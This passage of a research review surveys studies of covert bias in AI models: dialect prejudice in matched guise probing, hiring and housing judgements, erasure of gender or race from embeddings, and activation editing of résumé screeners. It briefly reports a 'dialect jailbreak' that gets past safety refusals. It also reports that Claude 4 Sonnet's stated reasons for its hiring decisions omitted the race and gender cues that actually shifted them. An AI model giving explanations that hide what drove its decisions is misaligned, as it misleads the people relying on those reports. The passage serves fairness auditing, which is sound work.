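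It is less certain that the fading in late layers causes the male answers. The model uses the image vectors at every layer to generate its answer, so it could use the female signal before that signal fades. Adding the female direction in late layers did not change the answers, possibly because late image vectors have little influence. But the addition was also smaller relative to the vectors, which are several times longer in those layers. The scores depend on LatentLens, and the researchers did not test how much another conversion method would change them.

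They also tested what other software might inherit from these vectors. For each ambiguous picture, they found the most similar images in a small gallery of people whose gender was visible. Around 70–80% of the nearest images for florists and preschool teachers showed women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the vectors are concentrated in a few directions, which makes distances between them unreliable. The women in the gallery also worked indoors in service jobs and the men outdoors in physical ones, so the test may have matched images by scene instead of gender. The researchers call the result preliminary and make no claim about real search or ranking systems.

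### Which measurement answers which question

To find out whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly, an auditor should test its decisions on realistic applications. A bias score for the tool's embedding cannot answer this question, because it leaves out the weights the tool applies to the embedding. The result of testing decisions can still depend on the measure used. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examined a system that ranks job applicants, using nine variants designed to reveal bias. The system appeared fair when judged by changes in score, the share of applicants who stayed in the top ten, and gaps in error rates. Differences appeared only in measures of ranking stability and quality.

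Measuring representational harm requires testing the outputs people will see, including responses to indirect questions and ambiguous cases. The image models passed when they could describe a worker neutrally but failed when they had to guess.

Developers who publish an embedding for others to use have no decisions to test yet. They can measure how the vectors differ between groups and warn users about biases a later system might pick up. Whoever builds that system still has to test it, because a low bias score on one set of words does not rule out bias in a task that depends on other words.

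Measuring representations also helps explain a biased output, especially when researchers change the vectors and observe what happens. It can also prevent a correction in the wrong direction. An audit of the image models' answers would find that they call too many florists male. But if the preliminary retrieval result holds up, an image search built on the same vectors would associate florists with women, so making the vectors more female to correct the answers could make the search worse.

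## Whether scale and human feedback remove dialect prejudice

When a prompt mentions Black people, OpenAI's GPT-4 tends to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". Increasing model size and training on human feedback may therefore have removed racial prejudice, or only its visible signs. Researchers can test this using dialect, which can suggest a person's race without naming it. A bias is overt if it appears when a prompt names the group, and covert if it appears in response to indirect signs such as dialect.

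In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models for covert bias against speakers of African American Language (AAL), which they call African American English. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so all are now old, but several later studies build on the same method.

### How matched guise probing works

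In the 1960s, sociolinguists began to play people recordings of one speaker using two languages or accents, and to ask what the speaker was like. The listeners' answers revealed their attitudes to the language, because the speaker stayed the same. Matched guise probing does something similar with a language model and written texts:

1. Take two texts with the same meaning. One tweet in AAL begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Its translation into standard American English begins "I am so happy".
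2. Put each text into the same unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says … tends to be".
3. Look up the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, such as "lazy", after each version.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, and average it over many pairs of texts:

q(lazy) = average of log [P(lazy | AAL text) / P(lazy | standard text)].

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after the AAL tweet and 0.2% after the translation, this pair would contribute log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the word more strongly with AAL. Words that are common everywhere get no advantage, because their frequency raises both probabilities by the same factor.

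Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets and nine versions of the unfinished sentence. They also ran the test on 2,000 tweets in the two dialects that were not translations of each other. This second comparison is less controlled because the topics can differ, but it is closer to hiring, where applicants write about different things. The results below combine both kinds of text unless stated otherwise.

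### Adjectives old and new

The researchers tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Meta's RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 37 adjectives from the list used in the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose the five adjectives that best described a given ethnic group. A similar study followed in 2012. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweet with the word "black" or "white".

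| Who or what made the association | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, text in AAL | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
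| GPT-4, text in AAL | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The researchers also scored how well each model's full ranking of adjectives matched the five that people chose in each study. A perfect match scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.16 on average. GPT-3.5's covert associations scored 0.47 against the 1933 study and 0.23 against the 2012 study. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 also scored lower against the 2012 study, and no model matched the 2012 adjectives significantly better than chance. GPT-4 was left out because OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely words.

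Hofmann and colleagues used people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, and concluded that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. But the people in those experiments described a group that the researchers had named, and could choose "musical" or "religious", whereas the models' scores measure which adjectives AAL makes more likely than standard English does. People might also have been harsher if they had judged the same tweets rather than African Americans as a group. The contrast between overt and covert stereotypes within each model is more reliable, because the adjectives and the scoring were the same. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all five of the strongest overt associations were positive and all five of the strongest covert ones were negative.

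### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The same method can test decisions if job titles or verdicts replace the adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues used 84 occupations and found that the models were slightly less likely to associate AAL speakers with any job at all. The jobs with the weakest link to AAL included psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree. Those with the strongest link included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of a job's link to AAL accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs. The relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 on its own, partly because that model linked AAL strongly with music and entertainment.

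In two further experiments, the models had to choose a verdict for someone accused of an unspecified crime, and a sentence of life or death for someone who had committed first-degree murder. The only evidence was one of the tweets, which had nothing to do with any crime. A third experiment asked whether the speaker's IQ was high or low. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the results by model:

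| Model | Convicted: AAL, standard | Sentenced to death: AAL, standard | Low IQ: AAL, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3%, 63.6% | 39.4%, 29.2% | 58.7%, 53.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7%, 60.9% | 33.4%, 30.0% | 72.1%, 60.4% |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1%, 13.0% | 72.8%, 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5%, 34.5% | 41.0%, 30.2% | 36.7%, 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8%, 35.3% | 10.5%, 6.2% | 94.5%, 83.0% |
| All models | 68.7%, 62.1% | 27.7%, 22.8% | 67.0%, 60.3% |

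The last row mostly reflects the older models, because the researchers tested them in more sizes. The gap in conviction rates was larger for GPT-3.5 (18 percentage points) and GPT-4 (14.5 points). Results varied across sizes of the older models, and the smaller RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 chose the death penalty more often for speakers of standard English.

These tasks are artificial, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge. A model with no real evidence can only rely on the wording of the tweet, and dialect might matter less if the prompt also contained a witness statement or a work history. But the experiments show that dialect alone can change a decision when the meaning of the text stays the same.

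### Whether any nonstandard writing has this effect

Many of the AAL tweets contain spellings such as "cus" and "feelin", which the translators often replaced with standard ones. The models might therefore have reacted to informal or nonstandard writing in general. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues calculated a "stereotype strength" for different kinds of text:

strength = average q of the adjectives that the 1933 study tied to African Americans − average q of the other adjectives.

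A positive value means that the text makes the old stereotypes more likely, compared with a standard English version. These are the results:

| Text | Strength |
|---|---|
| Short stories in AAL | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| Tweets in AAL | 0.097 |
| Standard English tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| "finna", an AAL word for "going to" | 0.070 |
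| "fixin to", a Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| "he am going", an error that AAL does not contain | −0.005 |

AAL had a stronger effect than either of the other dialects, so a general bias against dialects cannot fully explain AAL's effect. The random errors made the tweets much harder for the models to predict than AAL did but had only half the effect, so the models' failure to understand the text is not the only cause.

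Random errors still produced half the effect, which is a lot. Hofmann and colleagues point out that some of the errors imitated AAL by chance, such as by deleting "is" or the last letter of "going". A general reaction to errors could also explain part of the effect. In RoBERTa, the effect was nearly as strong for Indian English (0.046) as for AAL (0.053).

Random errors also don't make a text casual, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of informality. The untranslated tweets provide a better test, because those in standard English were often just as casual. The gaps remained with these tweets, at 2.7 points for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences, compared with 8.5 and 3 points for the translated tweets. Differences in topic could account for some of the gap in the untranslated tweets.

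The researchers ran the tests in the table only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. For GPT-3.5, they used a less direct test, inserting AAL grammar into standard English sentences. The stereotype strength was 0.072 for sentences with one AAL feature and 0.174 for sentences with at least three. That links the effect to AAL grammar, but sentences with more AAL features also depart further from standard English. The evidence against a general reaction to nonstandard writing is therefore weaker for the newer models, which had the largest gaps in convictions.

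### What size and human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues report that larger models predicted AAL text better but had more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. This pattern comes from comparing stereotype strength in the smallest and largest versions of each model. GPT-3 is included because OpenAI trained it without human feedback, unlike its successor GPT-3.5.

| Model | Covert strength | Overt strength |
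|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5, largest | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| GPT-3 | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.187 | −0.119 |

Covert prejudice grew with size in T5 and RoBERTa and hardly changed in GPT-2. It was higher in GPT-3, which is roughly a hundred times larger than the largest GPT-2. None of these comparisons suggests that size reduces covert prejudice.

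The claim that size reduces overt prejudice has less support. Overt prejudice weakened with size in T5 and RoBERTa, but GPT-3 had the highest value in the table. In the researchers' comparison by size, GPT-3.5 was the only model in the largest class, so its low overt prejudice could result from human feedback rather than size.

The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 supports that explanation. Human feedback made the overt stereotypes weaker and much more favourable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the five strongest adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (The version in *Nature* prints −0.22 without its minus sign, which does not fit the reported test result.) The covert adjectives stayed at about −1.1, and the small rise in covert strength was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates the gap" between overt and covert stereotypes,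 but the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that human feedback did not remove dialect prejudice because developers knew to look for overt racism but not covert racism. The web contains both, including parodies of AAL. Filters and human feedback remove much of the overt racism, but common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The small amount of natural AAL in pretraining data and the lower accuracy of reward models on AAL, described earlier, fit this explanation. The explanation may also apply beyond dialect, since the image models in the previous section mostly did not mention a worker's gender until they had to guess it.

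More recent studies also find that models can understand a dialect without treating it equally. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that language models recognise matched texts in standard English and other dialects as having the same meaning, but still perform worse on the dialects. The disparities build up through tokenisation, pretraining, later training and use. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Though far larger than GPT-2, the models preferred continuations in standard English even after a passage in AAL. Neither result measures what a model associates with the speaker, but both suggest that newer models still treat dialects unequally.

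### Judging two texts side by side

Matched guise probing presents one text at a time, but employers usually compare applicants with one another. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects dialect bias. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and three models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. All three models were more than a year old when the study appeared in June 2026.

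The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the tweets separately in one condition and side by side in the other. Unlike the probabilities in the earlier study, these ratings were answers that a user would see. To measure the gap, the researchers calculated

d = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences.

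When the models rated the tweets separately, all three gave standard English higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. The effect was medium-sized for articulation, with d between 0.59 and 0.69, but d was below 0.2 for determination.

Rating the tweets side by side generally widened the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average, and it showed large gaps on every trait except determination. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.0-mini also had larger gaps on most traits. The effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

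These ratings may partly reflect a preference for standard writing. The researchers asked the models to rate the content of the tweet, not the person who wrote it. When the models rated the tweets separately, the gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which a model could judge from spelling and grammar. The gap was smallest for determination, which has more to do with the writer's character. A preference for standard writing could still harm an applicant if the job does not require standard English.

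Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This made little difference when the models rated tweets separately, though the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 were somewhat smaller. When the models rated tweets side by side, naming the dialect widened the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini.

They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who had found much more favourable associations in overt tests. But Hofmann and colleagues removed the tweet and named a race, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and named its dialect. A model could describe Black people favourably and still give AAL a lower rating, whether or not the dialect is labelled. Kondapally and colleagues' results do show that naming the dialect is not enough to make a model correct its judgement.

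### What fine-tuning achieved

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by training it to give the AAL version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard English version. This treats the standard English ratings as correct, which they defend on the grounds that those ratings were less negative.

When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced d for about half of the traits and increased it for the others. The paper's accounts of which traits improved contradict each other, so only the overall result is clear. When the model rated tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Simply instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs.

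Even equal ratings would not prove that the associations were gone. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave both tweets the same intelligence rating but assigned that rating a different probability for each tweet. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that training on the ratings may align a model only superficially.

### Race or prestige in housing decisions

AAL differs from standard American English in both its association with a racial group and its prestige, so comparing only these two dialects cannot show which difference a model responds to. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, added two more varieties for this reason, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin both have mostly Black speakers but differ in prestige. A model that responded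 only to race should judge their speakers about equally, while one that responded to prestige should favour speakers of Nigerian Standard English.

Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing the same meaning in all four varieties, and tested ten open-weight models on them. The models judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, which showed whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable", producing more than half a million scores.

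Researchers found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Housing is a natural place to look for this because landlords have shown the same behaviour. Abdullah explains in Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that in telephone experiments from the late 1990s onwards, American landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income or credit history.

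Abdullah notes that this kind of bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, not in the text it writes, so ordinary tests of outputs will not detect it. This makes it harder to know how much harm the bias does. A screening tool that ranks tenants by these probabilities would pass the bias on directly, while a chatbot that writes a neutral reply might not. Kondapally and colleagues' results suggest that the bias can also appear in written answers, at least when a prompt asks for ratings.

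### Dialect compared with a stated identity

Users sometimes tell a chatbot who they are, and sometimes reveal it only through how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared these two cases in Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, both from 2025. They asked the models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics.

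In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no identity but wrote the request in AAL, Singaporean English or standard English. The sentence to be completed was the same in all six versions. Running them on two models produced 26,628 responses.

Stating a Black identity made refusals more likely and moved the answers further from the original Wikipedia text. Writing the request in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero and brought the answers closer to the original than requests in standard English did. But the answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", because the dialect seems to get past safeguards that respond to explicit words.

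This experiment measured how models treat the person asking, not how they evaluate someone, so it does not test the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found. It supports their explanation that safety training is triggered mainly by explicit mentions of a group. The result is mixed for dialect users, who got more direct answers but less protection from hostile content.

One weakness of the dialect signal is that it came from a single request per dialect. The AAL version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Haq and Saldías refined the requests with a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but did not have native speakers write them. The models may have responded to the casual tone of "Yo" as much as to AAL.

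### Accents and the newest models

Models that process speech can also respond to a speaker's accent, which a transcript does not show. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio-language models on open-ended tasks, using recordings of speakers with different first languages. It measured how much each model's answers varied with accent, and repeated the test on a second set of recordings with other sentences and first languages.

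In both sets, accent made the most difference when the model gave advice and the least when it reviewed a job candidate. In the second set, the average scores were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing candidates, so an audit that covered only hiring would have missed much of the variation. The models also ranked similarly in the two sets (correlation 0.76), and DeSTA was the most biased model in both. The second set had only 24 speakers, so individual voices could have affected the size of the differences, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one set because it appeared in both.

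None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models have the same covert prejudice. Matched guise probing is hard to use on commercial models if their developers restrict access to word probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues' method needs only written ratings, so outside researchers could use it on any model that answers questions.

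## Whether removing group information makes evaluations fairer

Human feedback made GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes more favourable but left its covert ones in place. Early attempts to remove gender from word embeddings had a similar result. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two of these attempts. Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection subtracts a gender direction from word vectors after training. GN-GloVe concentrates gender in the last number of each vector during training, so that users can leave that number out.

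Gonen and Goldberg selected words that leaned strongly male or female in the untreated vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that refer to gender by definition. An algorithm sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters without any information about gender. In a second test, a nonlinear classifier learned from 1,000 words and predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others. The table shows how often each test matched the original leaning:

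| Test | Projection: untreated, treated | GN-GloVe: untreated, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |

Gender information remained because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. After the projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé screener that learned to penalise some of these words could therefore penalise the others too. The percentages cover only the most gendered words in an old type of embedding, so a typical word may retain less gender information.

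Erasure has since become much more thorough. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to turn each vector into a new one, and a second network to rebuild the original from the new vector and the person's gender. Because the second network is given gender, the new vector does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any statistical link between the two. On short biographies, new classifiers could predict gender from the erased vectors with only about 56% accuracy, which is close to guessing. They could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56–61% for the previous best method at the same level of erasure.

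Simai and colleagues warn that erasing an attribute does not guarantee fairness. Their theory assumes that the erased attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender is often not independent of qualifications.

### Adding a known bias to real admissions scores

Isley and colleagues tested how removing group information affects decisions, using the 1,112 applications to a master's program. Nobody can observe an applicant's true quality, so they treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth and added a bias of known size. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1, then added it to the score if the applicant was a man or subtracted it if she was a woman. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, women lost an average of 5 points relative to men, on a scale from 4 to 20.

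They prove how much of this bias a model passes on. In a correspondence experiment with male and female versions of each application,

bias = bias with the true scores + 2b × D.

D measures how clearly the representation reveals gender. It is the average difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the representation hides the change, D is 0 and the bias in the labels has no effect on the comparison. If the representation reveals gender perfectly, D is 1 and the comparison includes all of the bias. The result assumes that the added bias depends only on gender.

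For ordinary embeddings, D was 0.91. The bias with the true scores was −0.64, which is the preference for female versions described earlier. Under Isley and colleagues' second proposition, missing features can explain this preference.

With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of the male version, and with b = 2.5 it gives 3.91. The two terms cancel at about b = 0.35, so a correspondence experiment would find no bias there, although the labels would disadvantage women by 0.7 points. The measured bias broadly followed the formula as b increased.

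To estimate the effect on admissions, Isley and colleagues admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The share of women among them fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

### Three ways to take gender out

Orthogonalization changes the embedding so that none of its features correlates with gender. Ideally the result is independent of gender, but then any admissions rule based on it must admit women in proportion to their share of applicants. In the opening example, women make up half of the candidates but 60% of those with public service. A school that wanted public service would have to ignore some of it to admit equal numbers of men and women. Orthogonalization can therefore penalise whichever group is better qualified on average.

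Subtracting the average difference between men's and women's applications also did not fully remove the bias in the correspondence experiment. One likely reason is that this difference also reflects their experience and studies, while the experiment changes only names, pronouns and similar signs of gender.

Redaction replaces those signs with neutral ones before the embedding model processes the application. The male and female versions become identical, so their scores must be equal. But gender also affects how people write and what they have done, so the probe described earlier could still predict gender after redaction, with an AUC of 0.813. A model trained on biased labels can use these remaining traces, and the correspondence experiment will not detect this because it never changes those traces.

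In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in résumés without names. They generated 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men and women from four ethnic groups. The 18 language models they tested identified gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980 and ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but identifying gender took a combination of details. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages only and rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

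The models generally ranked résumés with details typical of Chinese and white men highest, and résumés with details typical of Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, which probably signal ethnicity and gender more strongly than real résumés do. Some details, such as membership of a robotics club, could also be relevant to a job. But job relevance cannot fully explain the rankings, because the four models tested on résumés that differed only in language most often preferred the version associated with Chinese applicants, for jobs that did not require a particular language.

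Marginalization leaves the embedding unchanged. It scores a male and a female version of each application and uses a weighted average of the two results, which again removes any difference between the versions. This helps if the difference comes from prejudice in the labels, but if gender is a proxy for a missing feature, it takes away points that women deserved on average. Isley and colleagues think this happened in their data.

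### Choosing what to include instead

Isley and colleagues propose rubric embeddings, which are representations made of scores on criteria that experts have named as relevant. They took criteria from the officers' scoring guide and used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the information from each application. To look for missing criteria, they examined cases where their model and the officers strongly disagreed.

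The final rubric had 396 items. Transcripts supplied 335 of them, such as grades in microeconomics or calculus, and recommendation letters supplied 39, such as how strongly the writer supported the applicant. The other items came from essays (14) and résumés (8). The researchers left out demographic information. A probe predicted gender from the rubric embeddings with an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.996 for ordinary embeddings.

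The methods had these results across the range of added bias:

| Method | Score gap between male and female versions | Class admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Grows with the bias in the labels | Almost no women at the largest bias, and lower quality |
| Orthogonalization | Moderate | Lower quality than with the rubric |
| Redaction | Zero by design | Less balanced and lower quality than with the rubric |
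| Marginalization | Zero by design | Generally better than the other two removal methods, but far fewer women and weaker academic records than with the rubric |
| Rubric embeddings | Almost zero | Most balanced by gender, with the highest true scores |

The rubric did well partly because it contained less information. Ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric did, but the true scores worse. Adding the embeddings to the rubric also made its predictions of the true scores worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem on added features explains this. Once a model has the features that determine true quality, additional features mainly help it reproduce the bias in the labels.

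### How far the admissions results extend

Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as the true measure of quality, which favours the rubric because they had built it from the officers' scoring guide and revised it to match the officers' judgement. If the officers overlooked something important, the rubric probably omits it too, and this comparison cannot reveal the omission.

A check with a different outcome partly answers this objection. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers used first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the true outcome and added a bias in favour of men. Students selected using the rubric had higher actual grades than those selected using ordinary embeddings, and the gender balance changed much less as the bias grew. This check covers only students the program had already admitted. In the main experiment, the rubric was also competitive on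 the admitted class's previous grades and test scores, but it was not always best.

The effects on admissions were similar when an openly available embedding model replaced OpenAI's, although the open model passed on less of the bias (D was 0.67 instead of 0.91). Adding a bias in favour of white applicants also gave similar results, but the researchers could not run a correspondence experiment for race because they had no applications with altered signs of race. All of this evidence comes from one program and from bias that the researchers added themselves.

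The evidence that missing features caused the original bias is weaker. The estimate of −0.64 has a margin of ±0.56, so the model's preference for the female version could have been as small as 0.08 points. The marginalization results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not identify a missing feature and add it to the embeddings.

A rubric can also be incomplete even when the score gap is zero. When Isley and colleagues kept only a random 10% of the features in their rubric models, the gap between male and female versions stayed near zero, but the quality of the admitted class fell. Comparing the two versions tests whether gender changes the score, so it cannot show how much relevant information the score leaves out.

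A rubric also cannot correct a bias towards one of its own items. In another experiment, the researchers added points for applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric included these subjects, so the model learned to overvalue them. It still gave the male and female versions of an application almost the same score, and more women were admitted than with ordinary embeddings. But the true scores of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below those of the class selected using ordinary embeddings. The researchers had exempted the three subjects from the penalty on large weights, which made the bias easier to learn.

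### Why erasure has a price when groups differ

Orthogonalization lowered the quality of the admitted class, and He and colleagues prove that a better erasure method could not entirely avoid this kind of loss. They study privacy, but the proof applies equally to evaluations of people.

The experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

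Suppose a linear score averages 10 points higher for patients with a collapsed lung, and patients with the same diagnosis get the same average score whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average

10 × (0.88 − 0.11) = 7.7

points more than patients without one, simply because more of them have a collapsed lung. LEACE, the linear eraser described earlier, makes these two averages equal. The score must therefore either stop separating the diagnoses on average or treat patients with the same diagnosis differently. If it keeps its 10-point difference between diagnoses in both groups, a patient with a tube must score 7.7 points less on average than a patient who has the same diagnosis but no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to help detect the tube.

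The same calculation applies to the opening example, where public service is worth 10 points and is 20 percentage points more common among women. Suppose the representation contains the test result, public service and gender, and LEACE erases gender from it. A linear score that still gives public service 10 points must rate a woman 2 points (10 × 0.2) below a man with the same record, even though the labels are fair. If the representation contains only the test result and public service, LEACE removes public service entirely, because it is the only entry correlated with gender.

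The proof also has a nonlinear version. If a representation is completely independent of an attribute that is associated with the outcome, no score based on the representation can both predict the outcome and be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. The same conflict therefore applies to Simai and colleagues' stronger eraser when the attribute is associated with the outcome, a case their assumption of independence excludes.

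TC-LEACE, He and colleagues' variant that works within each diagnosis, avoids the forced shift. It leaves the difference that arises because patients with and without a tube have different rates of collapsed lungs. These are the AUCs on new patients:

| What the model detects | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
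| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

For the linear model, TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused, and the tube was about equally detectable after either method. Most of the information remained in nonlinear form, so neural networks lost little accuracy on the diagnosis and could still detect the tube after either method.

Orthogonalization did worse than either. It subtracted the average difference between patients with and without a tube, which included the difference due to their diagnoses. Within each diagnosis, this made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than in the original vectors, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the vision model.

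The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the two attributes. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. TC-LEACE clearly reduced the loss only for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, and the improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The hospital result comes from a single pair of attributes, and only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

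TC-LEACE preserves whatever association exists between the attribute and the task label, which makes sense if the label is a reliable diagnosis. But if the label is a past hiring decision and recruiters were prejudiced against women, TC-LEACE would preserve the effect of that prejudice.

### Editing a language model as it reads a résumé

The best recent evidence for removing group information comes from language models that decide directly whom to interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

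In simple prompts, these instructions kept interview rates similar across groups. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. This remained true when the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

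Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared as a reason in its explanations.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' activations, the vectors that a model computes internally for each token as it reads. Their method, affine concept editing, has four steps:

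1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial texts about, for example, Black and white people, and compute the average activation for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average extends along u, and take the midpoint, m.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − m)u.

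If the two groups' average activations along u are 1 and 3, the edit sets every activation's component along u to 2 and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender together. Setting the component along u to zero instead, as a plain projection does, made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In the four open models they edited, the differences in interview rates typically fell to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white college, such as Georgetown. The researchers had derived the directions from names and explicit descriptions, so the edit generalised to a sign of race it was not based on. Anyone redacting the résumés would have had to find and remove that sign in advance.

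Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

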